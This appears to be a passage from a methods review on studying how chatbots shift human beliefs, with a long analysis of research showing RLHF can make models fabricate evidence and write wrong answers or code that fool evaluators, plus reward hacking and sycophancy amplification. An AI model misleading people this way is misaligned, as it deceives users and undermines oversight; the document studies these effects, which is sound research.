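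A fact-checker that identifies nearly every false headline may still fail to improve people's discernment. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people in the United States 20 true and 20 false political headlines and asked whether each was accurate, yes or no. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. It labeled 18 of the false headlines as false, but it also labeled four of the true ones as false and gave an uncertain verdict on another 13. Belief in the four mislabeled headlines fell by about 13 percentage points. Overall, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in a control group that saw no fact-checks, a difference that could be due to chance.

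Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because participants believed more of the true headlines. An experiment with only false headlines would not have measured most of that benefit.

When people answer yes or no and half the claims are true, discernment gives the same information as the share of correct answers:

share correct = 50% + discernment ÷ 2

When most of the claims in a test are false, people can score higher just by becoming more doubtful. For example, people might believe 70% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones before a conversation, and 60% and 30% afterward. They are no better at telling true claims from false ones, but if 80% of the claims are false, their share of correct answers rises from 62% to 68%. If half are false, it stays at 65%. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*,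 Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) used equal numbers, giving participants two real and two fake news items to discuss with a model in each session.

Some researchers replace subtraction with *d′* ("d-prime"), which converts the two shares into positions on a bell curve before subtracting one from the other. In the example above, d′ stays at 0.78. But if people become so doubtful that they believe only 40% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, discernment is still 30 points while d′ rises to 1.03. Because the two measures can lead to different conclusions about whether people improved, researchers should choose one before they see the results. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants asked to tell AI-generated videos from human-made ones got 62% right, with an average d′ of 0.66 and almost no tendency to favor either answer.

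Neither measure shows whether people know when they are right. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* measured that ability separately and found that Democrats were no better at it than Republicans.

The response scale may affect discernment too. Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 papers on how people judge news. In studies with a four-point scale, people rated true news 1.28 standard deviations above false news. The gap was 0.37 smaller in studies with yes-or-no answers and 0.41 smaller in those with a six-point scale. These studies also differed in other ways, so the scale may not be the cause, but comparing results from the same scale is safer.

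### False positives, false negatives and total error

When people judge whether a model's answers are correct, they can make two kinds of mistake. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that they judge to be correct, and the *false negative rate* is the share of right answers that they judge to be wrong. To find the total error rate, researchers weight each by how common those answers are:

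total error = share wrong × false positive rate + share right × false negative rate

Suppose that people judge 200 answers, half of them wrong. They accept 40 of the 100 wrong answers and reject 30 of the 100 right ones, which makes 70 mistakes, or 35%. The developer then trains the model further. It still gets half its answers wrong, but people now accept 65 of the 100 wrong ones, while the false negative rate stays at 30%:

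before: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 30% = 35%

after: 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 30% = 47.5%

The false positive rate rose by 25 percentage points but total error rose by only 12.5, because half the answers were right and people judged those as well as before. The share of accepted answers that were wrong also rose, from 40 of 110 (36%) before the training to 65 of 135 (48%) afterwards.

Total error also depends on the model's accuracy. If the new model got 80% of its answers right, with the same error rates of 65% on wrong answers and 30% on right ones, total error would be 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 30% = 37%. That is close to the original 35%, although the wrong answers are far more convincing. A study should therefore report the model's accuracy and both error rates, all for the same set of answers. Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after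 training. This makes the comparison fairer, but readers can't use those rates directly in the formula, which covers all answers.

### How often people would switch by chance

If an advisor always argues against someone's first answer, every switch looks like successful persuasion. But a person who was only guessing might have chosen differently the second time anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of such a switch as

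(1 − *c*)/2

where *c* is the person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone who has no idea switches half the time. With a confidence of 0.2, the baseline is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 40%. This was also about the average in the final conversations of the student experiment, so the advisor's 79% success rate should be compared with 40%, not with zero.

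Unlike the Brier score, this formula contains no squares, so averaging people's confidence first gives the same result as averaging their individual baselines. Its weakness is that it assumes people choose again at random, in proportion to how likely they think each answer is. Someone who slightly prefers day 5 may choose it every time, which would put the real rate of chance switching below 40%. People may also change their minds because they had longer to think.

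A control group that doesn't talk with an advisor makes this assumption unnecessary. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people chose that answer 46% of the time. People who took the quiz alone also got about 30% of answers wrong, so most of that 46% can't be attributed to Claude's arguments.

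## Choosing the comparison and ruling out other explanations

A comparison group that takes the quiz alone shows how accurate chatbot users would have been without the chatbot. Testing whether a leaflet, a search engine or a well-informed friend would have helped just as much requires other comparison groups. The choice of group can change the conclusion, since a chatbot that helps more than nothing may help no more than a search engine.

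### What each comparison answers

Suppose researchers test people on new tenancy rules, and those who first talk with a chatbot get 70% of the questions right. The table compares this group with six others, using made-up scores for all of them.

| Comparison group | Correct | Chatbot's lead | What the lead measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 50% | 20 points | Everything about the conversation, including the extra time to think |
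| Conversation on an unrelated topic | 52% | 18 points | Talking about tenancy rules, beyond merely chatting |
| Static text with the same facts | 70% | 0 points | The back-and-forth |
| Web search | 72% | −2 points | Using the chatbot instead of a search engine |
| Human adviser | 65% | 5 points | Using the chatbot instead of a person |
| Same chatbot, told to be brief | 67% | 3 points | The change in instructions |

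The developer could truthfully advertise a 20-point gain, but a tenants' charity that already hands out a good leaflet would not benefit from replacing it with the model.

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a spring 2025 trial with 1,297 parents whose children were or might have been unvaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Some parents talked with GPT-4o for three minutes, and others spent at least three minutes with government health materials. Compared with parents who did neither, those who talked with the chatbot in its default style rated themselves 0.48 standard deviations more likely to vaccinate, and those given the government materials rated themselves 0.53 standard deviations more likely. The trial measured an intention rather than a belief with a correct answer,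 but the problem of comparison is the same. Scheffler, in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test".

Comparing a chatbot with a static text isolates the effect of conversation only if the two have the same content. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a "static bot" that had nearly the same instructions as the chatbot but wrote a single paragraph on each question. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, some participants received one message from GPT-5.2 about the conspiracy theory they had described, and others had a full conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and 14.6 after the conversation. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%, so the exchange may have added a fair amount or nothing.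 However, the model wrote each message for a particular person, and a general leaflet might do worse.

When people use a model to look up ordinary information, the natural comparison is a web search, which Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used. Liu and colleagues used human partners in their quiz, which is a more complicated comparison because people and models differ in knowledge, typing speed and much else. Listeners may also respond to the label "AI", which researchers can test separately by changing only what listeners believe about their partner. *Just the Facts* cites an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking with an AI or a human expert.

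Even when two groups differ only in the instructions given to the model, its replies can differ in several ways. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, which used GPT-4, researchers told the model in one group to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 52% fewer words, made 32% fewer factual claims and did much less to build rapport. Belief fell by 13.8 points in this group and by 10.9 with the usual instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference had been larger, researchers still couldn't have told whether the shorter replies or the weaker rapport caused it.

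### Regression to the mean

Many of these experiments select people who gave an extreme answer, and those people tend to answer less extremely the next time. For example, 300 people might all have a usual belief of 50% in some claim. Their ratings vary from day to day, so on any given day a third answer 40%, a third 50% and a third 60%. Researchers who want believers admit only the 100 who answer 60%. When those 100 rate the claim again later, their average drops 10 points to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

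Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions and correlate at *r*, a standard estimate of the second rating is

second rating = overall average + *r* × (first rating − overall average)

If ratings average 40% overall and first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.9, people who first answered 80% would be expected to answer 76% the second time. A conversation that did nothing would therefore appear to have reduced their belief by 4 points.

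Regression to the mean also affects questions. If researchers pick the questions that a pretest group got wrong most often, they partly pick questions on which that group happened to do badly, and a new group will do better on them without any help. Pretesting the questions on more people reduces the problem.

A randomized control group accounts for regression to the mean, because random assignment gives both groups the same tendency to drift. *Just the Facts* included only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Control participants talked with the model about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system, and their belief in the theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points among those who discussed the theory. Regression to the mean therefore explains at most a tenth of the larger drop.

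The beliefs of people selected for uncertainty can also drift. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, which would include some who usually reject the theory and some who usually accept it. They left out a control group because participants in earlier experiments who discussed something else had shown almost no change in belief. But those participants were believers, and uncertain people's beliefs may drift differently.

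Even a small drift would matter when testing whether a model is better at raising false beliefs or lowering them, as these researchers did. In their first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. If belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, the model's real effects would be a rise of 15.0 and a fall of 10.7, and the gap between them would grow from 1.5 points to 4.3. The gap changes by twice the drift because the drift reduces the measured rise and adds to the measured fall. The total difference between the two groups would still be 25.7 points.

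### What random assignment identifies

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the moment of assignment, but participants then help shape the conversations they have. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll answers with an insult and the conversation escalates. The differences between the two people that led to such different conversations may also affect the attitudes being measured.

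An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For two conditions *z* and *z′*, random assignment identifies

average of *Y*(*z*) − *Y*(*z′*)

where *Y*(*z*) is the outcome a person would have if assigned to *z*. This is the effect of being assigned to one kind of conversation instead of another. It includes whatever people then do with the assignment, such as asking good questions or giving up after one message.

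The effect of something said during the conversation is a different estimand. Suppose people who received ten facts from a chatbot learned more than people who received three. The facts may have helped, but curious people also ask more questions, receive more facts and learn more from each one. Adjusting for age or education wouldn't remove this difference in curiosity, and adjusting for the earlier part of the conversation is difficult because nearly every conversation is unique. The same objection applies to Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversations with more claims were more persuasive.

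Fresh and Shin recommend randomizing something closer to what the researchers want to study. To learn whether citing a source helps, researchers could let each conversation run to the third reply and then decide at random whether the model adds a source. This identifies the effect of adding a source at that point, but not at other points. Researchers can also limit the model to a fixed set of replies, though this makes the conversation less natural.

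The assigned condition also has to stay the same throughout the study, but developers can update a model while an experiment is running. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro during the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues.

### When the model doesn't follow its instructions

Models sometimes refuse to argue for a falsehood, and it is tempting to drop those conversations. In the third experiment by Costello and colleagues, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it was supposed to promote the conspiracy theory, it failed to do so in 14.8% of conversations, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Across everyone assigned to that condition, belief rose by 4.6 points, which implies a rise of about 7.8 points when the model did as it was told:

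(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

Both figures are useful. The 4.6-point figure estimates the effect of giving this model this instruction, whether or not it refuses (an *intention-to-treat* effect). The 7.8-point figure covers only the conversations in which the model tried to mislead.

The 7.8 points are not directly comparable with the effect of arguing against conspiracy theories, where the model followed its instructions 99.5% of the time. The model may have refused mainly when a theory was especially hard to defend. If so, dropping the refusals would remove those theories from one group and leave them in the other, which undoes the randomization.

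To solve this, the researchers worked out whether the model would also have followed the opposite instruction, and kept only the conversations in which it would have followed either. Among all participants, arguing against the theory moved belief 6.4 points further than arguing for it. In the matched conversations, the gap was 3.1 points (uncertainty range 0.1 to 6.1). Refusals therefore seem to account for about half of the gap. This analysis was exploratory and applies only to theories that the model would argue both ways.

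When refusals are common, the result can change greatly depending on whether the analysis includes conversations where the model didn't follow its instructions. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Participants also wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they were to share them. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on what people would post as arguing for it, compared with 28 times as much when every conversation was included.

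### Participants who guess the hypothesis

People who rate a belief before and after a model argues against it can probably guess what the researchers hope to find. Some may change their rating to please them, which psychologists call a *demand effect*.

Studies that tried to produce demand effects have found small ones. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the experiment was about. On average, this did not change the results. Offering people money to respond as the researchers expected also made no difference on average, though it did in some of the experiments. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) influenced what participants thought the researchers wanted, to see how far their responses would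 move. Across 11 standard tasks, the limits they estimated averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

If the standard deviation is 20 points, 0.13 standard deviations is 2.6 points. That is small next to a 13-point fall in a conspiracy belief, but about half of a 5-point gain in accuracy.

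These findings may not fully apply to conversations. Mummolo and Peterson note that people in a survey experiment usually see only one version of the material, within a longer questionnaire, which makes the purpose hard to guess. The purpose is easier to guess when a chatbot spends ten minutes arguing against someone's belief. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) reports a less reassuring explanation from Sood, who has studied the quality of online surveys: participants may show no demand effects because they are barely paying attention. People typing replies to a chatbot are probably more attentive.

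Evidence from conversations is more limited. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the researchers warned one group that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and by 10.9 without it. The warning could plausibly have reduced persuasion by as much as 6.1 points or increased it by as much as 2.5, so this is weak evidence that it made no difference.

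Costello and colleagues argue indirectly that participants were not just trying to please the researchers. Models that raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory did little to make them share posts supporting it, although a wish to please should have affected both answers. But a participant might move a private slider to please the researchers and still be unwilling to endorse a conspiracy theory in public, even in a mock post. Paying for correct answers is a more direct safeguard because it gives people a reason not to answer just to please.

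### Outside help, bots and dropout

Participants can look up answers or ask another chatbot. If people in the control group do this, their accuracy rises and the chatbot under test looks less useful. If people talking with a misleading model check its claims, the model looks less harmful. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an online study of a bargaining game, used a comprehension test to help keep out bots, but notes that someone asking a chatbot on a second device is much harder to detect. Researchers can check for outside help by adding a question so obscure that hardly anyone could answer it from memory. If 15% of people get it right, many of them are probably looking things up.

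Some participants may be bots, or may let a model write their answers. Estimates vary with the date and the task. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a summer 2024 survey in which about a third of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. The title of *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) is more reassuring, though it also describes such submissions as "routinely approved".

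Tests for detecting AI agents among study participants work for a while. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that recruited through Prolific, cites a test of a video check that 98% of the site's participants passed, compared with only 17% of AI agents. But in 2025 models could already solve some of the tests that psychologists had proposed for catching bots, and *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns that the problem is getting worse.

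Researchers can work out how many bots it would take to explain a result. If 3% of participants were bots and each moved 30 points toward the model's position, they would add 0.9 points to the average change. An effect of that size couldn't account for the fall reported in *Just the Facts*. *Just the Facts* also screened participants with a CAPTCHA and used a model to flag answers that seemed to be written by AI.

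Dropout causes bias when different kinds of people leave different groups. People who dislike being contradicted may quit when the model challenges them, and those who stay will then look easier to persuade. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people left after starting the full conversation, compared with 0.8% in the single-message group and 2.4% in the control group. When the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original belief, the conversation's effect relative to the control group fell only from about 13 points to 12.5.

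A harsher assumption makes little difference here either. If all 18 people who left the full conversation had become 20 points more convinced of their theory, average belief in that group would have fallen by 12.8 points instead of 14.6. With 30% dropout, similar assumptions could erase the effect. This problem is greater in experiments that contact people again weeks later, because more people drop out.

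### How many people are needed

An experiment can avoid all these problems and still be too small. Suppose researchers want to detect a 5-point difference in accuracy between two groups, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% *power*) and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. The number of people in each group is

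*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large, 2.5 points, requires four times as many people, or about 1,000 per group.

The standard deviation depends on the test. If each person answers a single question and half of them get it right, the standard deviation is 50 points, and detecting the same 5-point difference requires about 1,570 people per group. Asking each person several questions reduces that number.

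Measuring accuracy both before and after the conversation reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can account for what people already knew. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, the required number falls by about half, from 251 to 251 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 128. The first measurement might change how people respond to what follows, but Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested such designs with six classic experiments and more than 13,000 responses, and recommend them for most purposes.

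Comparing two versions of a conversation requires more participants than comparing a conversation with nothing, because the difference is usually smaller. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* had 333 people in its main group and between 127 and 164 in each variation. This gave it 80% power only for differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the conversation's total effect, so it could have missed a moderate difference between two versions. Researchers also need to recruit far more people than they will analyze. Of the 3,988 people who began that experiment, only 1,290 were included in the final analysis, largely because many of the others didn't describe anything that counted as a conspiracy theory.

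### Why simulated participants can't replace people yet

Language models could replace human participants at little cost, and nobody would have to be misled. This would work only if the models changed their answers as people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* with 391 people in the United Kingdom. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it and rated it again. Participants did this for universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs.

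Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then predicted each person's second rating. They received the person's first rating, demographic details, personality scores and familiarity with the topic, along with the same comments. For five of the six models, predictions that were too high and too low roughly canceled out, so the average prediction was close to the actual average. Predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.90 scale points on average. The models predicted changes in ratings more often than people made them, but the predicted changes were smaller. When the models also had to predict the first rating, all six were systematically wrong about the second.

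The models also could not predict which comments each person would find convincing. For every model, the correlation between its rankings and people's was close to zero. This is a serious problem for research on misleading answers, which often aims to learn which arguments persuade which people.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found similar problems with 12 openly available models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. The models imitated 341 people who had rated true or false statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and then been able to revise their own. When the models were given only demographic details and personality scores, the best one's first ratings correlated at 0.31 with those of the people it was imitating. Compared with the people, the models generally changed their ratings more, and 11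 of the 12 followed others' opinions more closely.

Richer information about each person may make simulated participants more accurate. Proma and colleagues cite a study in which models given long interviews with about 1,000 people reproduced those people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But repeating an existing opinion is easier than predicting how it will change, and a real conversation is probably harder to simulate than a reaction to three comments. For now, simulated participants are better suited to rehearsing an experiment, such as checking whether a chatbot follows its instructions before real people talk with it.

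### Consent and debriefing

Participants can leave an experiment believing something false, so researchers who deliberately mislead them need their consent beforehand and have to correct the falsehoods afterward. Asking for consent is tricky because a full explanation would reveal what the model will do. Costello and colleagues told participants that they would be talking with an AI and that information in the study might not be accurate, but didn't say which side the AI would take. If demand effects are as small as Mummolo and Peterson found, researchers may often be able to reveal more than they do.

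A *debriefing* is the explanation participants receive at the end of a study. Costello and colleagues used a two-stage debriefing for everyone whose model had been told to promote a conspiracy theory. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions and was told to rebut each false claim. The researchers measured belief a third time to check that the correction had worked on average.

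A model can mislead people with true claims, as GPT-4o often did when it had to be accurate. Rebutting false claims may not be enough in such cases, and the debriefing also has to supply what the model left out. People who quit halfway may miss the debriefing, so researchers should arrange to send them a written correction.

Once researchers have corrected everyone in the debriefing, they also can't measure how long the false belief would have lasted. They could wait a month before correcting people, but participants might repeat the claim to others or act on it in the meantime.

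## Testing whether training makes a model more misleading

To test whether ordinary training makes a model more misleading, researchers need to compare versions of the model that have had different training but receive the same instructions. Telling a model to argue for a wrong answer shows only how persuasive it can be on request.

Researchers ask a model the same questions before and after RLHF. People who don't know which version wrote an answer say whether they believe it is right, and the researchers check these judgments against the answer key. If RLHF only made the model better at the task, people would approve more of its answers because more of them were right. If RLHF made it more misleading, approval would rise by more than correctness, and people would accept a larger share of its wrong answers.

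Wen and colleagues released the first systematic study of this kind in September 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They looked for an effect they call *U-Sophistry* ("U" for "unintended"), in which a model gets better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although its developers wanted correct answers. They contrast this with *I-Sophistry*, in which researchers intentionally produce misleading behavior through special instructions, training data or rewards.

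### Training the models

The experiment had three setups, two with reading questions and one with programming. For the reading questions, the researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a small model even in 2024. They first trained it to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it.

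They then ran RLHF twice, with different reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same collection of stories. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

For programming, the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters. They didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. The reward imitated hurried human judgment well, but nobody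 rated the programs used in training, so this setup is further from ordinary RLHF than the other two.

### Judging the answers

Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, a freelancing site, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage but had three minutes for each answer, too little time to carefully read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests.

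The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 programmers. After a practice round, they dropped readers who were often wrong, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and programmers who cheated or wrote careless tests. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than the original group.

Both versions of each model answered 250 questions per dataset, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. The researchers chose 100 questions that both versions got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. They then weighted the results to reflect how often each kind of case occurred.

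RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them.

| Setup | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
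| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reported that accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50% with the general reward model. In programming, accuracy started at about 35%.

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators who could consult the story misjudged more than half of the answers, which is worse than chance.

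The table also makes it possible to estimate which mistakes became more common. If accuracy stayed the same, the rise in error is the extra wrong answers that people accepted plus the extra right answers that they rejected. The rise in approval is the first minus the second. With the task-specific reward model, error rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6.0:

extra wrong answers accepted: (15.6 + 6.0) / 2 = 10.8 points

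extra right answers rejected: (15.6 − 6.0) / 2 = 4.8 points

So people also got worse at recognizing right answers. By the same calculation, nearly all the extra mistakes in programming came from people accepting wrong programs.

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. Without this restriction, RLHF could raise a model's false positive rate without making its arguments more convincing. If RLHF taught the model to answer the easy questions, its remaining mistakes would be on hard ones, where people are easier to mislead. On the reading questions, the restriction also means that both versions argued for the same option, since each question had only one wrong option. Any difference in how people judged the two versions there must come from the arguments or from chance.

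The restriction leaves only about 100 questions in each setup. If one person judged each answer, the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, so the study is better evidence that false positives increased than of the size of the increase.

Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward model, 76% of readers with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers, so a few unusually gullible evaluators don't explain the results. The evidence from the programmers is weaker because there were so few of them and the result was only just statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading setup).

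People also didn't try less hard with the model's output after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on programs the model wrote after RLHF and 540 on those it wrote before, and they wrote slightly more tests for the later programs. Both groups were working close to their time limits, though, so the study can't show whether they would have caught the errors with more time.

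### How the answers misled people

One reading question asked what would happen if money were redirected toward open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more funds. Before RLHF, the model argued that publishers could spend the money they would have made from subscriptions, although they would no longer be collecting it. After RLHF, it presented what looked like quotations from the text, with named researchers and figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. Even if the figures were genuine, they were about national economies and wouldn't show that publishers gain. The evaluator accepted the answer, citing the statistics as a reason.

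The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found the made-up evidence more convincing after RLHF. The trained model also made better use of real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it argued more consistently. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, and the one from after RLHF passed only 26.8%. The earlier program's mistake was in a short, separate function where the evaluator could find it. The later program used nested loops that were hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on tests, and the program passed them all.

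The training had rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, so it is unsurprising that they got better at passing easy tests. It is less obvious that they would pass tests that evaluators wrote later and that played no part in the training. (A detector that worked almost perfectly on deliberately planted faults was little better than guessing on these programs.)

### Faults in the training

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on this work. When they ran the code, they found two problems with the reading setups.

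First, neither reward model saw the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's response, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the story. Second, the model in training saw only the beginning of the story, because the code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens. To estimate how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one had enough information to settle the answer. GPT-4o judged that it didn't in about 86–88% of cases. This is only a model's judgment, but GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it understood most of them.

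A model that can't work out the answer can raise its reward mainly by making its arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, either A or B depending on the run.

They then changed the setup with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model explain its reasoning before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, though the training curves in their appendix show a rise from 36% to 70%. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team lacked the resources to rerun the other setups.

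Another run kept the new model and the other changes but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the stories. But the run did not bring back *reward hacking*, which Chandna and colleagues define here as the reward going up while accuracy goes down. This contradicts their statement that the missing information entirely explains the original reward hacking. Something else they changed must have mattered too, such as the newer model or the order of reasoning and answer.

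Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also leaves out the result that matters most for listeners, which is that the reward rose while accuracy hardly improved in the run without full stories. The answers in that run may have become more convincing without becoming more correct, as happened in the original study. Testing this would require people to judge the answers, and they did not repeat that part of the experiment.

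They found a milder problem in programming. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions (their summary puts it at 35%) and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest the token limit encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. That is plausible, but they didn't retrain the programming model to test this explanation.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues responded that the missing information was part of the design, because shortened texts and limited information are realistic in human evaluation. Wen added that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Human raters often work under such limits, but the judges in that study had other help that the reward models lacked. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without a story, but the paper doesn't explain the omission, and Chandna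 and colleagues found no mention of the shortening. Readers would reasonably have assumed that the models had the text they were answering questions about.

### How much of the finding still stands

These faults affected how the models learned, not how people judged their answers. The evaluators had the passages, didn't know which version had written an answer, and accepted more of the wrong answers from the version trained with RLHF. The study is still good evidence that training can make a model more misleading without anyone intending it. It is much weaker evidence that standard RLHF does so, because a developer who trains a model to answer questions about a document would normally supply the document.

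A mathematical analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, helps explain why the reward model's information matters. RLHF usually aims for a high reward while keeping the model close to its original behavior. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward)

where *β* is how strongly the training pursues the reward. Suppose a user says something false, and a model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. The odds of agreement are 0.25. If every answer that agrees scores one unit higher than every answer that corrects, and *β* is 1, the odds rise to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, and the model now agrees about 40% of the time. If the corrections score one unit higher instead, agreement falls to about 8%.

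RLHF can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answers the reward model favors. In tests without human participants, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models commonly favored agreement. Likewise, on the reading questions, a reward model without the story will tend to score right and wrong answers similarly if they are equally polished, so training mostly rewards polish. A reward model that has the story can score right answers higher.

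Even good training could make the remaining mistakes more convincing. Suppose that in the rerun, where accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the false positive rate had risen as much as it did in the original study with the general reward model. The share of all answers that were wrong and that people accepted would be:

before: 51% × 46.7% ≈ 24%

after: 28% × 70.2% ≈ 20%

People would end up with slightly fewer false beliefs overall, although each wrong answer would be harder to catch. In the original study, where accuracy didn't improve, the same calculation gives a rise in false beliefs from about 22% to 35%. Both are rough estimates, because they apply the false positive rates to all wrong answers.

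### Training for correct answers instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. People judged these models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the answers more misleading. If these runs used the same shortened stories, it also suggests that models could still learn to answer more accurately without the missing text.

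Rewarding the model for correctness made evaluators more confident and better calibrated about the programs. On the reading questions, though, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so it did not encourage better explanations. The explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

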